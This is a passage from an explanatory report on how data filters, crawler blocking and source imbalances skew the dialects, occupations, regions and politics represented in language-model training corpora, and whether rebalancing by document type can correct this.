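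Combining the predictions of several partisan versions gave better results than any single version. On false claims, the combination scored 90.9 and the best single version scored 88.6. This could be a reason to include text from both sides instead of leaving out political text, but combining several models often helps regardless of what they were trained on.

The experiment is a limited guide to current chatbots. It used small, old models that had finished their original training, and its centrist Reddit collection came from non-political forums. The political compass test also focuses on Western debates, and critics consider some of its statements vague. But these limits don't easily explain the main result, which is that two collections of the same document type moved the same model in opposite directions.

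### Writing that filters remove

A filter can lower a group's share within every document type, which limits how far reweighting the types can raise that share. The blocklist used for C4 is the clearest example. Dodge and colleagues estimated each page's dialect with a model based on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

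If a blocklist removed African American English and White-aligned English from the invented corpus at the rates given for each, African American English would fall from 4% to 2.5% of forum threads. Rebalancing the remaining pages by document type could not then raise its share of the corpus above 2.5%.

However, the blocklist wasn't the main reason for the shortage of African American English in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rate and number of pages imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the list. The rest of the shortage must come from the crawl, other filters or the dialect model, which may miss features of a dialect in text that is more formal than a tweet.

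Lucy and colleagues studied filters on a larger scale, using 10.3 million websites with a page about their creators. They took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on it. For most of the filters, they calculated which groups of creators would lose pages if the filter removed the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter affected all groups equally, each would lose about 10% of its pages. The copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% of those from estate agents' sites. When only the highest-scoring 10% of all pages were kept, 38% of the pages from news correspondents' sites remained.

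Individuals' pages fared better under the quality filters than organisations' pages, which the researchers hadn't expected. Simple rules developed for DeepMind's Gopher model removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages, which tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on the filters. The study didn't measure race or gender, because few people state them on such pages.

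Geography had the largest effect on filters that identify English text. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Part of the difference came from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about products and equipment. But Asian pages still scored lower on all four language filters when the researchers controlled for topic. Some of the pages were in two languages, and others contained names that the filters misidentified as foreign text.

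Some of these preferences resemble preferences for document types. The copy of GPT-3's filter favoured news sites and disfavoured blogs, so fixing the shares of news articles and blogs in advance would offset part of its effect. But rebalancing could worsen the bias against home inspectors. Much of their writing probably advertises a service, so a developer who cut product pages to improve benchmark scores would remove even more of it.

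Stranisci and colleagues examined which people are mentioned in text that filters flag. They took 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged and compared how often each filter flagged them. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check what a chatbot receives or writes.

| System | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people | Mentions of men | Mentions of women |
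|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

Every sentence in this comparison had already triggered at least one filter. The figures therefore show that the list of sexual words accounts for more of the flags on sentences about transgender people, not that the first list would remove 76.8% of all such sentences. To estimate how much ordinary text about each group a filter removes, researchers would need to run it on a random sample of sentences that mention the group.

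A blocklist of sexual words may flag a medical leaflet, a news report and an advertisement for pornography because they contain the same words. Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% of the pages that C4's blocklist removed belonged to largely sexual groups of documents, while others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. A developer with type labels could turn the blocklist off for research articles and legal texts, and recover some writing about minorities at little risk.

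### Writing that never reaches the corpus

Reweighting can't add text that the crawler didn't collect. Common Crawl chooses sites largely by how many other sites link to them, directly or indirectly, and it collects more pages from sites that score well on this measure. Baack points out that this makes communities on the margins of the web less likely to be included. A forum that few other sites link to may be missing, and if so, its share stays at zero whatever weight the developer gives to forums.

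Server locations suggest that C4 draws unevenly on English-speaking countries. In a sample of 175,000 of its web addresses, Dodge and colleagues found that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. Servers in India hosted 3.4% as many pages as those in the United States, and servers in Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent servers abroad, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

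Website owners also decide what crawlers may collect, and their decisions differ with their politics. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Outlets rated high for factual reporting also blocked it more often than those rated low (55.4% compared with 3.7%).

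The table applies these rates to an invented set of 300 outlets that all publish the same amount of text.

| Leaning | Outlets before blocking | Outlets after blocking | Share of news before | Share of news after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 100 | 80 | 33% | 37% |
| Neutral | 100 | 42 | 33% | 19% |
| Right | 100 | 96 | 33% | 44% |

A developer with document-type labels would notice that the amount of news had fallen by 27%. Sampling the remaining articles 1.37 times as often would restore news to its previous share of the corpus, but only 19% of that news would come from neutral outlets. The mix of document types would look correct even though the political balance within news had changed considerably.

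Real training data has shifted in the same direction, but by less. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also rated sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared links to them on Twitter. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from sites with strongly one-sided audiences grew from 27.7% to 31.0%, apparently counting only rated sites. In September 2022, these sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler about as often as sites with mixed audiences (3.0% against 2.6%). By 2025, the mixed sites were much more likely to block it.

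Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the growth. A one-sided audience also doesn't make a site partisan. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning sites include "student" with "Yale", and those most typical of the right-leaning sites include "Jesus" with "God", so some of these sites probably belong to universities and churches.

In smaller languages, one kind of website can dominate the corpus. Oepen and colleagues found that biblical sites supply more than half the documents in up to 25 of HPLT 3.0's language datasets, especially those for African languages. A model trained on such a dataset would learn the vocabulary and style of scripture much better than everyday speech.

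Reweighting is of limited use here because there is so little other text, and reweighting can't add new pages about subjects such as football or taxes. If biblical pages make up half of a dataset and the developer cuts them to 10% of the dataset, it shrinks by 44%. To keep it at its original size, the developer would have to use each non-biblical page 1.8 times on average.

Document-type labels might not even reveal the problem. Oepen and colleagues found it by counting web addresses. Many of the languages in HPLT 3.0 have no register labels, and where labels exist, a classifier might put a chapter of the Bible under Narrative, together with news reports and blogs. If the classifier is more accurate in some languages than in others, two corpora could also look more or less alike than they are.

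### Where labels can still help

A developer can use type labels to decide which remedy to try. Suppose a filter removes one group's pages at twice the rate of another's. The developer can compare the removal rates within each type, such as blogs, forums and product pages. If the rates are equal within each type, the gap arises because the groups write different mixes of types, and setting the share of each type in advance will correct most of it. If the gap remains within the types, the developer needs a different filter or more text from the affected group.

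Balancing by label also protects document types that a filter scores too low regardless of who wrote them. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, and poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels. Reserving a fixed share of the corpus for poetry would keep some of it in. The researchers recommend including more genres and deliberately collecting text from people whose views are otherwise poorly represented, which would reach groups that a wider range of genres might miss.

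Type labels also don't require anyone to guess an author's identity. Sampling by dialect or region would work better in the invented example, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that recording authors' demographic details at scale would involve invasive surveillance. Labelling a page as a forum thread carries much less risk. If a group writes mostly on forums, raising the share of forum threads may be an acceptable compromise, because it includes more of the group's writing without profiling its members.

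Balancing document types can reduce bias against a social group only if the developer knows which types the group writes. None of these studies measured how different social groups' writing is distributed across the CORE registers or WebOrganizer's formats. Researchers could start by running WebOrganizer's classifier on Lucy and colleagues' collection, which links pages to their creators' occupations and countries.

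### The missing experiment

Research on data mixtures has mostly pursued goals other than reducing bias. The survey *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field's goal as making training more effective and efficient. Wettig and colleagues judged their topic and format mixtures by benchmark accuracy. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) adjusts how much each part of a corpus counts during training, and acknowledges that this may change the influence of biases, "which is not evaluated in this study".

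A few experiments come close to testing whether balancing document types reduces bias. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, measured gender bias in small models trained separately on three collections, one of which consists of news articles. But they were testing a change to the training objective, and they didn't combine the collections in different proportions.

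In the Norwegian study of copyrighted text, the model's score for fairness and truthfulness fell after further training on newspapers. This suggests that more text of one type can affect fairness, and that professionally edited text doesn't necessarily improve it. However, the score combines the two qualities, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from bias.

Researchers could run a preliminary test on the Turku group's 12 existing models, which differ mainly in the kind of text they learned from. They could check whether the models differ in bias using Dodge and colleagues' paired questions about ethnic groups, a set of political statements and a sample of dialect text. Such small models may answer the questions almost at random, so it would be better to compare the probabilities they assign to each answer. If the models were about equally biased, there would be little reason to expect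 rebalancing to help much. If they differed clearly, the next step would be to train models on several mixtures and check whether bias changes with the share of each document type.
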